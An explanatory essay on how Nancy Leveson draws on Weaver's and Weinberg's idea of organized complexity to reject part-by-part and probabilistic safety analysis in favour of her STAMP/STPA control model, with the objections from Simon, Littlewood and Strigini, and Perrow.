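# Organized complexity in Nancy Leveson's case for systems theory in safety engineering

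## What is organized complexity, and how did the idea reach Leveson?

Organized complexity describes problems and systems in which many factors depend on one another in a structured way. They have too many connections for anyone to understand the whole by studying each part alone, and too much structure for averages to describe it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, builds her case for a new kind of safety engineering on this idea. She makes the case at book length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), which she wrote more for practising engineers than for scholars.

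Leveson trained as a computer scientist and began working on safety by chance. In her first week as a faculty member, Marion Moon, a safety engineer at Hughes Aircraft, phoned her about a torpedo project and a problem he called "software safety". Several of her colleagues had already referred him to someone else. She told him she knew nothing about it but agreed to take a look, and she was still working on it thirty years later. Around 2000 she became discouraged because engineers were diligently carrying out safety analyses that did not seem to have much effect on accidents. She decided that the methods rested on faulty assumptions.

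Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over a given time under given conditions. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident or a dangerous state and works backward to the combinations of events that could produce it. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from each way a component can fail and works forward to the consequences. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to it. In an earlier paper, *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson treats fault trees and failure modes analysis as two forms of a chain of events, in which the events are almost always component failures, human errors or releases of energy.

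The chain rests on the belief that accidents come from failing components, so that reliable components make a safe system. Leveson grants that this held for the fairly simple electromechanical systems of the past. To replace the chain with her own accident model, STAMP, she has to argue that newer systems are different in kind, and she uses organized complexity to make that argument in the book.

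### Weaver's billiard table

The distinction is much older than Leveson's use of it. Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, sorted the problems of science into three groups in *Science and Complexity* (1948). He was writing about the future of science as a whole and did not consider engineering accidents.

He began with what he called problems of simplicity. In his account, physical science before 1900 mostly dealt with two variables at a time, or at most three or four. His example is working out how the position of a single ivory ball on a billiard table changes with time. The problem is a good deal harder with two or three balls, but still possible. With ten or fifteen it becomes unmanageable because following every ball takes too much labour, even though the theory is the same and any one collision is as easy to analyse as before.

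If millions of balls roll about at random on a very large table, the problem surprisingly gets easier. Nobody can trace the history of one ball, but we can use statistical mechanics to calculate how many balls per second hit a given stretch of rail, or how far a ball travels on average before another one hits it. Weaver called this disorganized complexity (Weinberg and Leveson write "unorganized", with the same meaning). Each variable behaves erratically, or in a way nobody knows, but the whole has orderly average properties.

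Weaver's practical examples are the telephone exchange and the life insurance company. The people running an exchange can predict the average frequency of calls without knowing who will ring whom. An insurer can stay solvent without knowing when any one customer will die. Weaver found the insurance case especially instructive because nobody has a theory of one healthy man's accidental death comparable to the precise physics of one ball striking another, yet statistics works in both cases.

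The statistical method does need disorder, which Weaver illustrated by changing how the balls are arranged. He imagined them in a row parallel to one side rail, all set rolling in exactly parallel paths at right angles to the row. They never collide with each other, and they never touch two of the four rails. Every statistical prediction about collisions is therefore wrong, even though the balls and the laws of impact are unchanged.

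In the insurance case, suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1 in 100 chance of dying in a given year, independently. The company expects 100 deaths, with a typical deviation of the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 10. With a million customers it expects 10,000 deaths, give or take about 100, so the relative error drops from 10% to 1%. Now suppose the 10,000 customers all work in the same mine and only ever die together. The average is still 100 deaths a year, but it doesn't help the company plan for next year, because there will be no deaths in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 in the other one.

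The parallel row and the mine are both easy to understand once one knows the arrangement. Weaver was mainly interested in problems where the arrangement is also intricate. His examples include what makes an evening primrose open when it does, why one chemical is a poison when its mirror image, built from the same atoms, is harmless, and what the price of wheat depends on. Such problems involve "a sizable number of factors which are interrelated into an organic whole". Weather, acreage, tariffs and the price of other grains all affect the price of wheat, and one cannot vary two of them while holding the rest still, since farmers decide what to plant by looking at prices. Nor can one treat the factors like balls moving at random, because the links between them set the price.

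Weaver wrote that problems of organized complexity are marked by "the essential feature of organization". They often have a considerable number of variables, he said, but their importance does not depend primarily on that number being moderate. He called it an oversimplification to define them by size, as a neglected middle between problems with two variables and problems with billions. Fifteen balls on a pool table are a moderate number of things, but analyzing them is merely tedious, not a problem of organized complexity.

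Weaver thought science had to learn to deal with such problems within fifty years, and he saw two promising signs, both products of the war. One was the electronic computer, which he expected to make previously intractable problems solvable and to inspire new methods of analysis. The other was the use of teams drawn from many disciplines. To decide how to get convoys across the Atlantic, wartime planners had to consider the size and speed of the convoy, whether it should zigzag, how submarines attacked, and how well a lookout watches when he is tired, sick or bored. The groups that worked on such questions included mathematicians, physicists, physiologists and psychologists, and the British teams also had an endocrinologist and an X-ray crystallographer. Weaver did not propose a theory of feedback or control. Leveson, who treats safety as a matter of control, takes that part of her thinking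 from other writers, among them the cybernetician Ross Ashby and the British systems theorist Peter Checkland.

### Weinberg's version

By the early 1970s Weaver's scheme was familiar to general systems theorists, who were looking for principles that hold for systems of any kind, from cells to societies. Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the biologist who introduced the term "general system theory", wrote the opening chapter of Klir's *Trends in General System Theory* (1972). In it he credits Weaver with "a well-known statement" on the subject, though he already writes "unorganized complexity" where Weaver had "disorganized". He also describes organized complexity in terms of relations between "many but not infinitely many components", which leans towards defining it by size, as Weaver had warned against doing.

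The opening pages of computer scientist Gerald Weinberg's chapter in the same volume explain very well why analysis works on some systems, though they do not use the three classes. Weinberg asks how Newton calculated the orbits of the planets. In principle, he says, a system of *n* bodies involves 2ⁿ relationships, because any subset of the bodies might behave in its own way. For the roughly 100,000 objects in the solar system, that number has about 30,000 digits.

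Newton got rid of nearly all of it by simplifying. He ignored the small bodies, which left about ten bodies and 2¹⁰, or roughly 1,000, equations. Under his law of gravitation, the pull between two bodies does not depend on any third, so only pairs count, and ten bodies make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. The sun outweighs everything else put together, so he could ignore the pairs without the sun, leaving about ten. Finally, he could treat each planet together with the sun as a separate problem. Weinberg assumes that the work of solving a set of equations grows at least as the square of their number, so each of these steps saves far more work than it seems to.

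Weinberg describes mechanics as the study of systems for which its approximations happen to work, and none of those approximations is guaranteed to work elsewhere. He points out that the queen is a tiny fraction of a hive's mass, yet no student of bees would leave her out. Similarly, a psychologist could not predict how a family of three will behave by studying its members two at a time and adding up the results.

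Weinberg's *An Introduction to General Systems Thinking* (1975) distinguishes three classes: organized simplicity, where mechanical laws apply; unorganized complexity, where there is enough randomness for statistics to be reliable; and organized complexity, which is too complex for analysis and "too organized for statistics". These are Weaver's classes, but "problems of simplicity" has become "organized simplicity", so each name now indicates both how complicated a thing is and how orderly.

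Weinberg, however, made size a criterion again. *The Law of Medium Numbers* (Cook, 2010) summarizes his law that we should expect large fluctuations, and regular disagreement with any theory, in systems too large to study exactly and too small to study statistically. Atoms and stars are simple, for example, while birds are complicated, and an individual or a whole nation may be easier to understand than a small community. This is an appealing rule of thumb, but it can classify systems differently from Weaver's criterion, which is organization. The fifteen pool balls are a medium-number system with almost no organization, and a modern computer can follow them easily. A large economy has a huge number of members but is also highly organized. Weaver's criterion suits Leveson's purposes better, since a chemical plant or an aircraft is hard to analyse because of how its parts connect, whatever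 their number.

### Leveson's figure and her sources

Leveson introduces the scheme in the third chapter of her book, with a figure adapted from Weinberg. The figure has two axes, degree of complexity and degree of randomness, and three regions. The region for organized simplicity has the note "can use analytic reduction", which means dividing the system up, studying the pieces and putting the results back together. The region for unorganized complexity has the note "can use statistics". Organized complexity, where complexity is high but there is not enough randomness for statistics, has no such note. Leveson writes that systems theory was developed for systems of this type.

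The figure is a sketch. Neither axis has a unit, Leveson puts the word "complexity" in quotation marks, and an engineer could not use the figure to classify a particular braking system. Her text adds that systems of organized simplicity separate into subsystems that do not interact for the purposes of the analysis, and that one can examine the interactions in pairs, which is very close to Weinberg's description of Newton's procedure. In organized complexity, she says, the averages are "deranged by the underlying structure". The mine in the insurance example is a crude case of this.

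Leveson credits all this to Weinberg and, more loosely, to "system theorists". Her reference list includes Weinberg's 1975 book (number 207), a 1969 book by Bertalanffy and Checkland's *Systems Thinking, Systems Practice* (1981), but nothing by Weaver. Her 2004 paper on STAMP lists Checkland but not Weinberg or Bertalanffy.

The omission matters little as a question of scholarly courtesy, because Leveson tells readers that she has not tried to cite everything on her topics and leaves much of the basic material to her first book, *Safeware* (1995). But it does limit what one can say about influence. Bertalanffy's use of Weaver is documented, as is Leveson's use of Weinberg. Her references don't show whether Weinberg took the scheme from Weaver's essay, from Bertalanffy or from general discussion in the field. Weinberg and Bertalanffy wrote for the same volume in 1972, which makes it possible,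 but does not prove, that Weinberg took the scheme from Bertalanffy.

### What changed on the way

Leveson, writing in 2011, counts more kinds of system as organized complexity than Weaver did in 1948. Weaver's examples come from biology, medicine, economics and politics. He lists the automobile, the airplane and the hydroelectric plant as products of the science of simplicity, and he hoped that computers would help science to master organized complexity. Leveson keeps the biological and social systems and adds many of the complex engineered systems built since the Second World War. Another of her main examples is software, which she thinks fits the description particularly well. She thinks this explains why computer scientists have had such difficulty applying either analysis or statistics to software.

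Leveson also applies Weaver's categories to systems, whereas he applied them to problems, and this less visible change may matter more. In Weaver's scheme, one object can raise several kinds of problem. Predicting how many calls his telephone exchange will receive in an hour is a problem of disorganized complexity, but averages over callers don't help explain why a particular fault in the switching equipment cut off half the town. An aircraft also raises different kinds of problem. The load on a single strut can be a problem of simplicity, and the rate at which a certain bearing wears out across a large fleet can be studied statistically. How the crew, the autopilot and the airline's procedures will interact during a diverted landing is a problem of organized complexity.

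On Weaver's scheme, whether part-by-part analysis and statistics will work on an aircraft depends on what one wants to know, even if the aircraft as a whole is labelled organized complexity. Leveson says that an engineer can work out the reliability of a valve in isolation, and she denies only that one can work out its safety that way. Her argument therefore needs a reason to think that safety is always a question about the whole, and the three classes do not supply one by themselves.

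## Why does Leveson reject part-by-part analysis and failure statistics, and how does STAMP follow?

Leveson's reason is that safety is an emergent property, which means that it arises from interactions among the parts of a system and has no meaning for one part alone. She develops the argument across chapters 2 to 4 of her book without listing its steps, but they run roughly as follows:

1. Studying a system part by part gives correct results only if the parts act independently, behave the same alone as together, and combine by simple rules.
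2. Statistics gives correct results only if the parts behave randomly enough for averages to describe the whole.
3. Many modern engineered systems, especially those that contain software and people, meet neither condition.
4. Safety arises from the interactions among the parts, so an accident can happen even though every part works as specified.
5. Emergent properties depend on constraints on the parts and their interactions, and to impose such constraints is to exercise control.
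6. Therefore engineers should treat safety as a control problem, and should explain an accident by finding out why the controls did not keep the system within its constraints.

Leveson's claims about analysis and statistics support her conclusion only if safety, unlike weight, cannot be found by taking a system apart. An airliner is very complex, yet its weight is still the sum of the weights of its pieces. In *STPA Handbook*, a practical guide, Leveson and her MIT colleague John Thomas (2018) use weight as an example of a property that engineers can find by taking a thing apart. They also grant that the method's assumptions still hold for certain properties of modern, software-heavy systems.

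### What part-by-part analysis assumes

Analytic reduction divides a physical system into components, and its behaviour into separate events over time. According to Leveson, this works if the separation does not distort what is being studied. The components must operate independently, without feedback loops or other nonlinear interactions. They must behave the same on their own as they do in the whole. The rules for assembling them must be simple enough that analysts can consider the interactions separately from the components' own behaviour.

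These assumptions save a lot of work. Suppose a machine needs all three of its parts, each part works with probability 0.99, and the parts fail independently. Engineers can then calculate that the machine works with probability 0.99³, or about 0.97, without testing the whole machine. But if a fault in one part changes the load on the next, that figure may be wrong even if each part's probability was measured correctly.

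The handbook gives an example, from Ioana Koglbauer at the University of Graz, of a part that behaves differently in different surroundings. A flight simulator there has the same pedals as the real aircraft, but they often break in the simulator and don't break in the aircraft. When a real aircraft comes to a stop, its nose dips slightly. The simulator's software leaves this movement out, so pilots brake longer and harder than they need to. The best remedy is to change the software, but someone who examined only the pedals might buy stronger ones or blame the pilots.

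### Why averages do not rescue the analysis

Statistics can sometimes be used where reduction fails. It relies on the law of large numbers, by which observed values are more likely to lie close to the predicted average as the population grows. Leveson objects that this treats a system as a structureless mass of interchangeable parts. She gives no formula, but a standard one shows how correlation between parts limits the benefit of averaging. If *n* quantities each have standard deviation σ, and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρσ². The first term vanishes as *n* grows, but the second does not if ρ is positive. An insurer can plan ahead when its customers are independent because the second term is then zero. With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation of the average never falls below about 0.32σ, however many quantities there are.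 An analyst who knows the correlation can allow for it, but the parts of a chemical plant are not interchangeable, so an average over a valve, an operator and a computer program would be meaningless.

Assigning a probability to a failure also requires treating it as a random event, and Leveson and Thomas deny that this assumption holds for software or people. A bearing wears out at an unpredictable time, but a program with a design error does the same wrong thing whenever the same conditions arise, so a second copy offers none of the protection that a second pump would. Even a differently written second version can cause problems. In her 2004 paper, Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system. All the software problems found in flight testing came from the extra software that managed the redundancy, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

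In *Safety-III*, a later paper on healthcare, Leveson writes that systems theory should augment decomposition and statistics, not replace them, and that engineers still need to understand individual components. She rejects the belief that decomposition and statistics are enough for safety.

### An accident in which nothing failed

Her clearest case is an accident at a batch chemical reactor in England, which the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz described in 1982. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of water into a reflux condenser, which cooled the reaction. The programmers had an instruction for emergencies: if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the program was to leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. Leveson gives this sequence:

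1. Catalyst went into the reactor.
2. The computer started to increase the flow of cooling water.
3. A signal reached the computer, indicating that the oil in a gearbox was low.
4. The computer sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, with the water still at a low rate.
5. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents of the reactor escaped into the atmosphere.

Leveson defines a failure as a component's inability to perform its intended function, as set by its requirements. By this definition, nothing failed. The valves stayed where the computer had put them, the computer followed its instruction, and the relief valve opened under pressure as designed. The low oil level may have been a fault in the gearbox, but it did not heat the reactor, and a false signal would have had the same effect. The problem was the instruction to hold everything still, which is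 sensible when a plant is running steadily but dangerous when it is halfway through a change. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident.

A safety constraint limits how components behave or interact to keep the system out of a hazard, a state that leads to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. Here the constraint on the whole system was that the reactor must stay below a certain temperature. Once the designers chose a condenser to cool it, water had to flow into the condenser whenever catalyst went into the reactor. Leveson turns this into a rule for the software that the water valve must always be open when the catalyst valve is open. That wording is slightly too loose for the accident she describes, because some water was flowing, but not enough to carry off the heat.

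A more reliable computer would still have carried out the bad instruction. A failure modes analysis would cover a stuck water valve, a dead sensor or a stopped computer, but none of these occurred. A fault tree could in principle include an event such as "computer holds the water flow low while catalyst is reacting", so Leveson calls fault trees inadequate *if* they concentrate on component failure. She complains that in practice many contain a box labelled "Software Fails", which doesn't specify what the software might do. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, makes the related point that dividing an aircraft's job into functions does not help anyone find a function that the design lacks, or one that is unsafe as designed.

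### The objections to probabilistic risk assessment

Leveson thinks probabilistic risk assessment often goes wrong when it combines the probabilities of separate events. One of her examples is an assessment of an offshore oil platform, which assumed that a disaster starts with the failure of only one part, either the foundation, the supporting jacket or the deck. But a tight budget might lead the builders to use poor materials in all three, and one wave could then break them together.

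When a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a toxic gas in 1984, its vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts, refrigeration unit and various instruments were all out of operation. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five safeguards is out of operation 10% of the time. If the outages are independent, all five are out together 0.001% of the time. If cost cutting shuts down all five together 1% of the time, they are out together at least a thousand times as often. Leveson reports that cost cutting and political pressure at Bhopal had eliminated the refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce.

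Analysts can try to include a shared cause they suspect, but it is much harder to include a design error that nobody has noticed. An Air Force system had a relief valve and a backup, and an extensive risk assessment correctly put a low probability on both valves failing. The assessment had not included the possibility of a wiring error. The designers had wired the indicator lights to show that power had reached the first valve, not that the valve had moved. When an operator commanded that valve to open, the lights came on but the valve stayed shut. The operator therefore did not open the backup, and the system exploded. Leveson adds that anyone who had noticed the wiring error should have fixed it rather than assigned it a probability.

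She also warns that failure rates from older systems may not apply to a new design, especially if a computer now controls it. She says analysts either leave out software, complex human decisions and the quality of management or invent numbers for them. In the handbook's example, the manufacturer of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The estimate was badly off, though the example doesn't show which of Leveson's objections explains the error. In the book, she concludes only that there "may" be better ways than probabilities to understand and communicate risk.

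### Why a valve can be reliable but not safe

Leveson calls reliability a component property. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but no similar test can establish that the valve is safe, because safety depends on what flows through it, the state of the other valves and who is standing nearby. She therefore calls statements about the "safety of the valve" meaningless unless they include the context. In *Safety-III* she gives the example of a gun, which may be safe to fire in an empty desert but is not in a crowded mall, though it is equally reliable in both places.

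Leveson concedes in a footnote that this is "somewhat of an oversimplification". Magnetic interference or excessive heat can change how reliable a component is, so reliability also depends on surroundings, as with the simulator pedals. She answers that a component's basic reliability can still be defined and measured in isolation, while its safety is undefined outside a specific environment. This seems right as far as it goes. An engineer can write temperature and load into the valve's specification and test for them. To do the same for safety, the engineer would have to describe the rest of the plant in the specification, and would then be analysing the plant.

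A whole system can also have either reliability or safety without the other. A chemical plant may produce its chemicals very reliably while continually releasing toxic material. Operators who ignore an unsafe procedure are unreliable by the usual definition, but they may prevent an accident. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979, operators contributed to the accident by following the procedures they had learned. Improving one property sometimes harms the other. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often but may do more damage when it does, because it bursts at a higher pressure. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

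### From emergence to control

Leveson takes her account of emergence largely from Checkland. For example, biologists may eventually explain an apple's shape by what its cells do, but that shape has no meaning in a description of a single cell. Systems theorists arrange such descriptions in a hierarchy of levels. Each level has properties that do not exist at the level below, and those properties depend on constraints on what the lower-level components can do.

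Leveson gets from emergence to control by reasoning that if safety depends on how components behave and interact, something has to limit their behaviour and interactions to keep the system safe. Checkland holds that control always involves imposing constraints, and that describing it takes at least two levels, one constraining the other. In the handbook's example, if every airline chose its own times and routes, too many aircraft might try to land at Chicago at five in the afternoon. No airline can fix this by improving its own schedule, so air traffic control works a level above the airlines to keep aircraft apart and traffic moving.

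A controller needs four things. Leveson illustrates the process model with a thermostat, which is simple enough to show all of them:

| Condition | Meaning | In a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The controller has something to achieve or maintain | The temperature setting |
| Action | It can affect the state of the system | It can switch the heater on and off |
| Model | It has a model of what it controls | The current temperature, and how heating changes it |
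| Observability | It can find out the state of the system | A temperature sensor |

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) applies this scheme to accidents. Its most basic concept is the safety constraint, which replaces the event used in older models. The second is a hierarchical control structure, in which commands go down and feedback comes up. In a regulated industry, this structure can run from the legislature through regulators and company managers down to operators, computers and the physical process. Leveson draws one such structure for developing a system and another for operating it. The third concept is the process model, a controller's internal picture of the state and behaviour of what it controls.

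She interprets control broadly, to include interlocks, redundancy, procedures, regulation, company culture and self-interest. The model still includes component failures, but the analyst must also ask why the controls did not prevent the failure or contain its effects. Control is defined so broadly that it is hard to imagine an accident without some lapse in it. The handbook accordingly describes STAMP as a model, or a set of assumptions about how accidents occur, rather than a method of analysis.

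The loss of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, killing 193 people, shows what the hierarchy adds. The ship sailed with its bow doors open because the crewman who should have closed them was asleep. Leveson says that the people who decided on ship design, harbour design and scheduling each acted "reliably" on the information they had. That is harder to say of the crewman, so this is not purely an accident without failures. But the captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them. The open car deck let the water spread, and the first officer had left without waiting for the doors to close, to keep to the schedule. Waking the crewman would have saved that voyage but left all these conditions in place.

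The captain's process model was wrong because he thought the doors were shut. Leveson's example of the same problem in software is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as it landed. Sensors in the legs were supposed to report the landing, but unfolding the legs also produced false signals. The engineers who wrote the software had been told that such signals meant touchdown, and their requirements did not mention the false ones. They had also chosen to start the software early to even out the load on the processor. In the explanation Leveson adopts, the software's model changed to "landed" and it shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The software had the right goal and the engines responded to its commands, but its feedback could not distinguish a landing from an unfolding leg. The legs had behaved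 as expected, and the program had followed its requirements.

### Applying STPA to the reactor

Leveson and Thomas build System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on STAMP to find such problems before an accident. The analyst first defines the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the matching constraints, and then draws the control structure. Third, the analyst identifies unsafe control actions by asking when giving a command, leaving it out, mistiming it, stopping it too soon or continuing it too long would lead to a hazard. Finally, the analyst works out loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a safe command might have no effect.

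Thomas, in *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, uses the English reactor as an exercise, with an older numbering of the steps. His losses are deaths from toxic exposure and economic loss, and his hazards are a release of the toxic chemical and an inability to produce the product. In his control structure the operator tells the computer to start or stop the process, the computer opens and closes the two valves, and information about the state of the plant comes back. He then goes through the commands one at a time. These are his results for three of them, where X is a time limit that the engineers would have to determine:

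| Command | Unsafe if the computer... |
|---|---|
| Open the water valve | does not give it while the catalyst valve is open; gives it more than X seconds after the catalyst valve opens; stops opening the valve too soon |
| Close the water valve | gives it while the catalyst valve is open, or before the catalyst valve closes |
| Open the catalyst valve | gives it while the water valve is not open, or more than X seconds before the water valve opens |

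In the actual accident, the computer stopped increasing the water flow too soon, which matches the last entry in the first row. Thomas knew about the accident when he designed the exercise, so the match illustrates the procedure but doesn't test it. Reversing the entry gives the constraint that, while the catalyst valve is open, the computer must not stop opening the water valve before there is enough flow.

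The analyst then asks why the computer might break this constraint. One possible reason is that it is programmed to freeze every control when a fault appears, even if a reaction has started and does not yet have enough cooling. The engineers could change the instruction so that, in that case, the computer raises the cooling water to the required flow before freezing the controls.

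## Does the argument hold, and do the methods built on it find more hazards?

Leveson's argument works best on particular accidents, such as the one at the English reactor, where no part failed. Her general claim is that many modern systems are too interconnected to analyze part by part and too structured to treat statistically. This is harder to assess because the answer can differ between questions about the same plant. For example, statistics can describe how long its valves last, even if they can't describe how safe it is.

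An engineer needs some way to tell which questions call for systems theory. Leveson lists conditions for analyzing a system's parts separately but gives no way to measure them. Checking them requires studying how the parts interact, which is a large part of the analysis the engineer was trying to choose a method for. The label "organized complexity" is therefore more useful for explaining why a method failed than for choosing one.

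### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organizations, came closer to testing the argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He cites Weaver's essay and says his main concern is the same class of systems, those with organized complexity. But he concludes that studying many of these systems part by part gives a good approximation.

His example is a building whose outside walls insulate it perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and poorly insulating partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, temperatures vary widely between cubicles. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

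Suppose, for example, that the gap between two cubicles in the same room shrinks exponentially at a rate of 2 per hour, and the gap between two rooms at 0.02 per hour. After three hours, about 0.25% (e⁻⁶) of the gap between the cubicles remains, compared with about 94% (e⁻⁰·⁰⁶) of the gap between the rooms. The gap between the rooms takes nearly ten days to fall to 1% of its original size.

Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough. An analyst can check for this by tabulating how strongly each pair of elements interacts, grouping them by subsystem (here, cubicles by room), and seeing whether every interaction between subsystems falls below some small limit. Simon admits that hardly any of the conceivable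 tables would pass, but he thinks that nature contains plenty of systems that do, and that systems in which everything affects everything else about equally are much rarer.

This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks that organized complexity rules out analysis by parts. The best reply on Leveson's behalf is that software creates strong links between parts that would otherwise barely interact. Simon himself noted that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions over great distances. In the English reactor, the oil in a gearbox had no physical effect worth modelling on the cooling water, but the instruction to freeze the controls connected the two, only when a fault appeared. A table of interactions based on ordinary running would have had a zero for that pair. This link switched on suddenly, unlike the heat flows in Simon's building, which have fixed rates.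 *Simon on complexity* (2013) identifies non-linearity, which Simon did not discuss in 1962, as a problem for his view.

Leveson's own examples also support Simon in one respect. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately kept its parts loosely connected. They divided it into sectors and phases of flight, limited the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. These choices made the system nearly decomposable, in Simon's sense. Some complex systems can be separated into parts because their designers made them that way, and the safety engineer has to look for the remaining links between the parts. This claim is narrower and easier to defend than the claim that analysis fails for modern systems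 as a class.

### Backup channels and shared causes

Suppose a plant has two backup channels, either of which can shut it down, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail once in a million demands (0.001 × 0.001). But suppose 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as a mistake that a technician repeats on both. Shared causes then produce 50 joint failures in a million demands (0.05 × 0.001). The remaining failures coincide by chance about 0.9 times in a million (0.00095²), so the total is about 51. Eliminating all of these remaining failures would only reduce the total to 50.

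Such causes can be ordinary. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the sealing rings off three newly installed oil plugs.

Risk analysts have common-cause models to deal with this problem, and the 5% above is about the simplest of them. Leveson's oil-platform and Bhopal examples therefore count only against assessments that carelessly assume independence. Her better point is that a common-cause model still combines failures, so it misses the case where both channels correctly carry out the same bad instruction.

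Even when parts break, it may matter why. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) finds that few of the causes of the 2005 explosion at the Texas City oil refinery were random device failures. Most of the component failures that contributed came from inadequate maintenance procedures. An estimated failure rate for those components would have been accurate only while the maintenance stayed the same.

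### Putting a probability on software

Leveson and Thomas deny that software failures are random. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, answer this well in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They agree that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, but point out that its inputs come from an unpredictable world, so its errors occur at random times even though the program never changes.

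This answer makes probabilities meaningful for software, but it does not make very small ones measurable. Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission should be one in a billion. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the program, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing, after *t*₀ hours without a failure, is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give the program a 50% chance of surviving another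 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. The program would have to run for a billion hours without failing before the observer could give it an even chance of surviving another billion.

A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in a row, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

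Writing several versions of a program and letting them vote does not solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Weaker dependence could easily be missed. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

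Specialists widely accept these limits but disagree about what to do about them. The aviation guidance of the time asked developers for good practice and documentation but set no numerical target for software errors, because its writers did not trust the available estimates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly for the most critical systems. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can usefully quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

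Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, return to the dispute and defend probability against colleagues who would rather drop the numbers and insist on better engineering practices. They reply that nobody can show one set of practices is better than another without arguing about how often accidents will follow from each. They consider it a benefit if a calculation shows little reason to trust a flight-control program. They also reject any single limit for all software, which ranges from nuclear protection systems with a few lines of code to huge air traffic control networks.

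This defence is a stronger challenge to Leveson than the arithmetic of backup channels. She is right that probabilities built up from component failures leave out design errors, and Littlewood and Strigini made the same complaint about conventional hardware assessments in 1993. But people deciding whether to operate a plant still need some idea of how large the uncertainty about design errors is. In practice the two sides can agree on quite a lot. Littlewood and Strigini suggest, for example, designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. They mention British nuclear guidelines that barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant also needed separate safety mechanisms.

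### Is control the remedy?

Even if part-by-part analysis and statistics both fell short, it would not follow that control theory is the right alternative. Leveson's argument from emergence to control gives engineers a reason to look for lapses of control, but it doesn't show that they can find the important ones in advance.

STPA also takes systems apart, into control loops and single commands. Leveson could reply that this division keeps what a list of component failures leaves out, because each loop includes its feedback and the analyst judges each command in context, for example "while the catalyst valve is open". That is fair, but the analysis then depends heavily on the diagram. An analyst who forgot the reactor's gearbox alarm would still ask what happens if the computer stops increasing the water too soon, but would need to know about the alarm to see that it could be the cause. If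 the diagram lacked a whole controller, the analyst might not be prompted to consider that controller's commands at all.

The sociologist Charles Perrow warned that safety measures can themselves cause accidents. In his theory of "normal accidents", which he developed after Three Mile Island, he argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex, so that parts can affect each other in unplanned ways, and tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part quickly spreads. Extra safety devices add parts and interactions. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

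Leveson and colleagues agree with much of what Perrow says about redundancy but argue that he overlooks other ways to make a system safer. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary complexity, or shape connectors so that nobody can plug them in wrongly. Dulac and colleagues add that the most cost-effective measures often reduce complexity, and that designers can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink.

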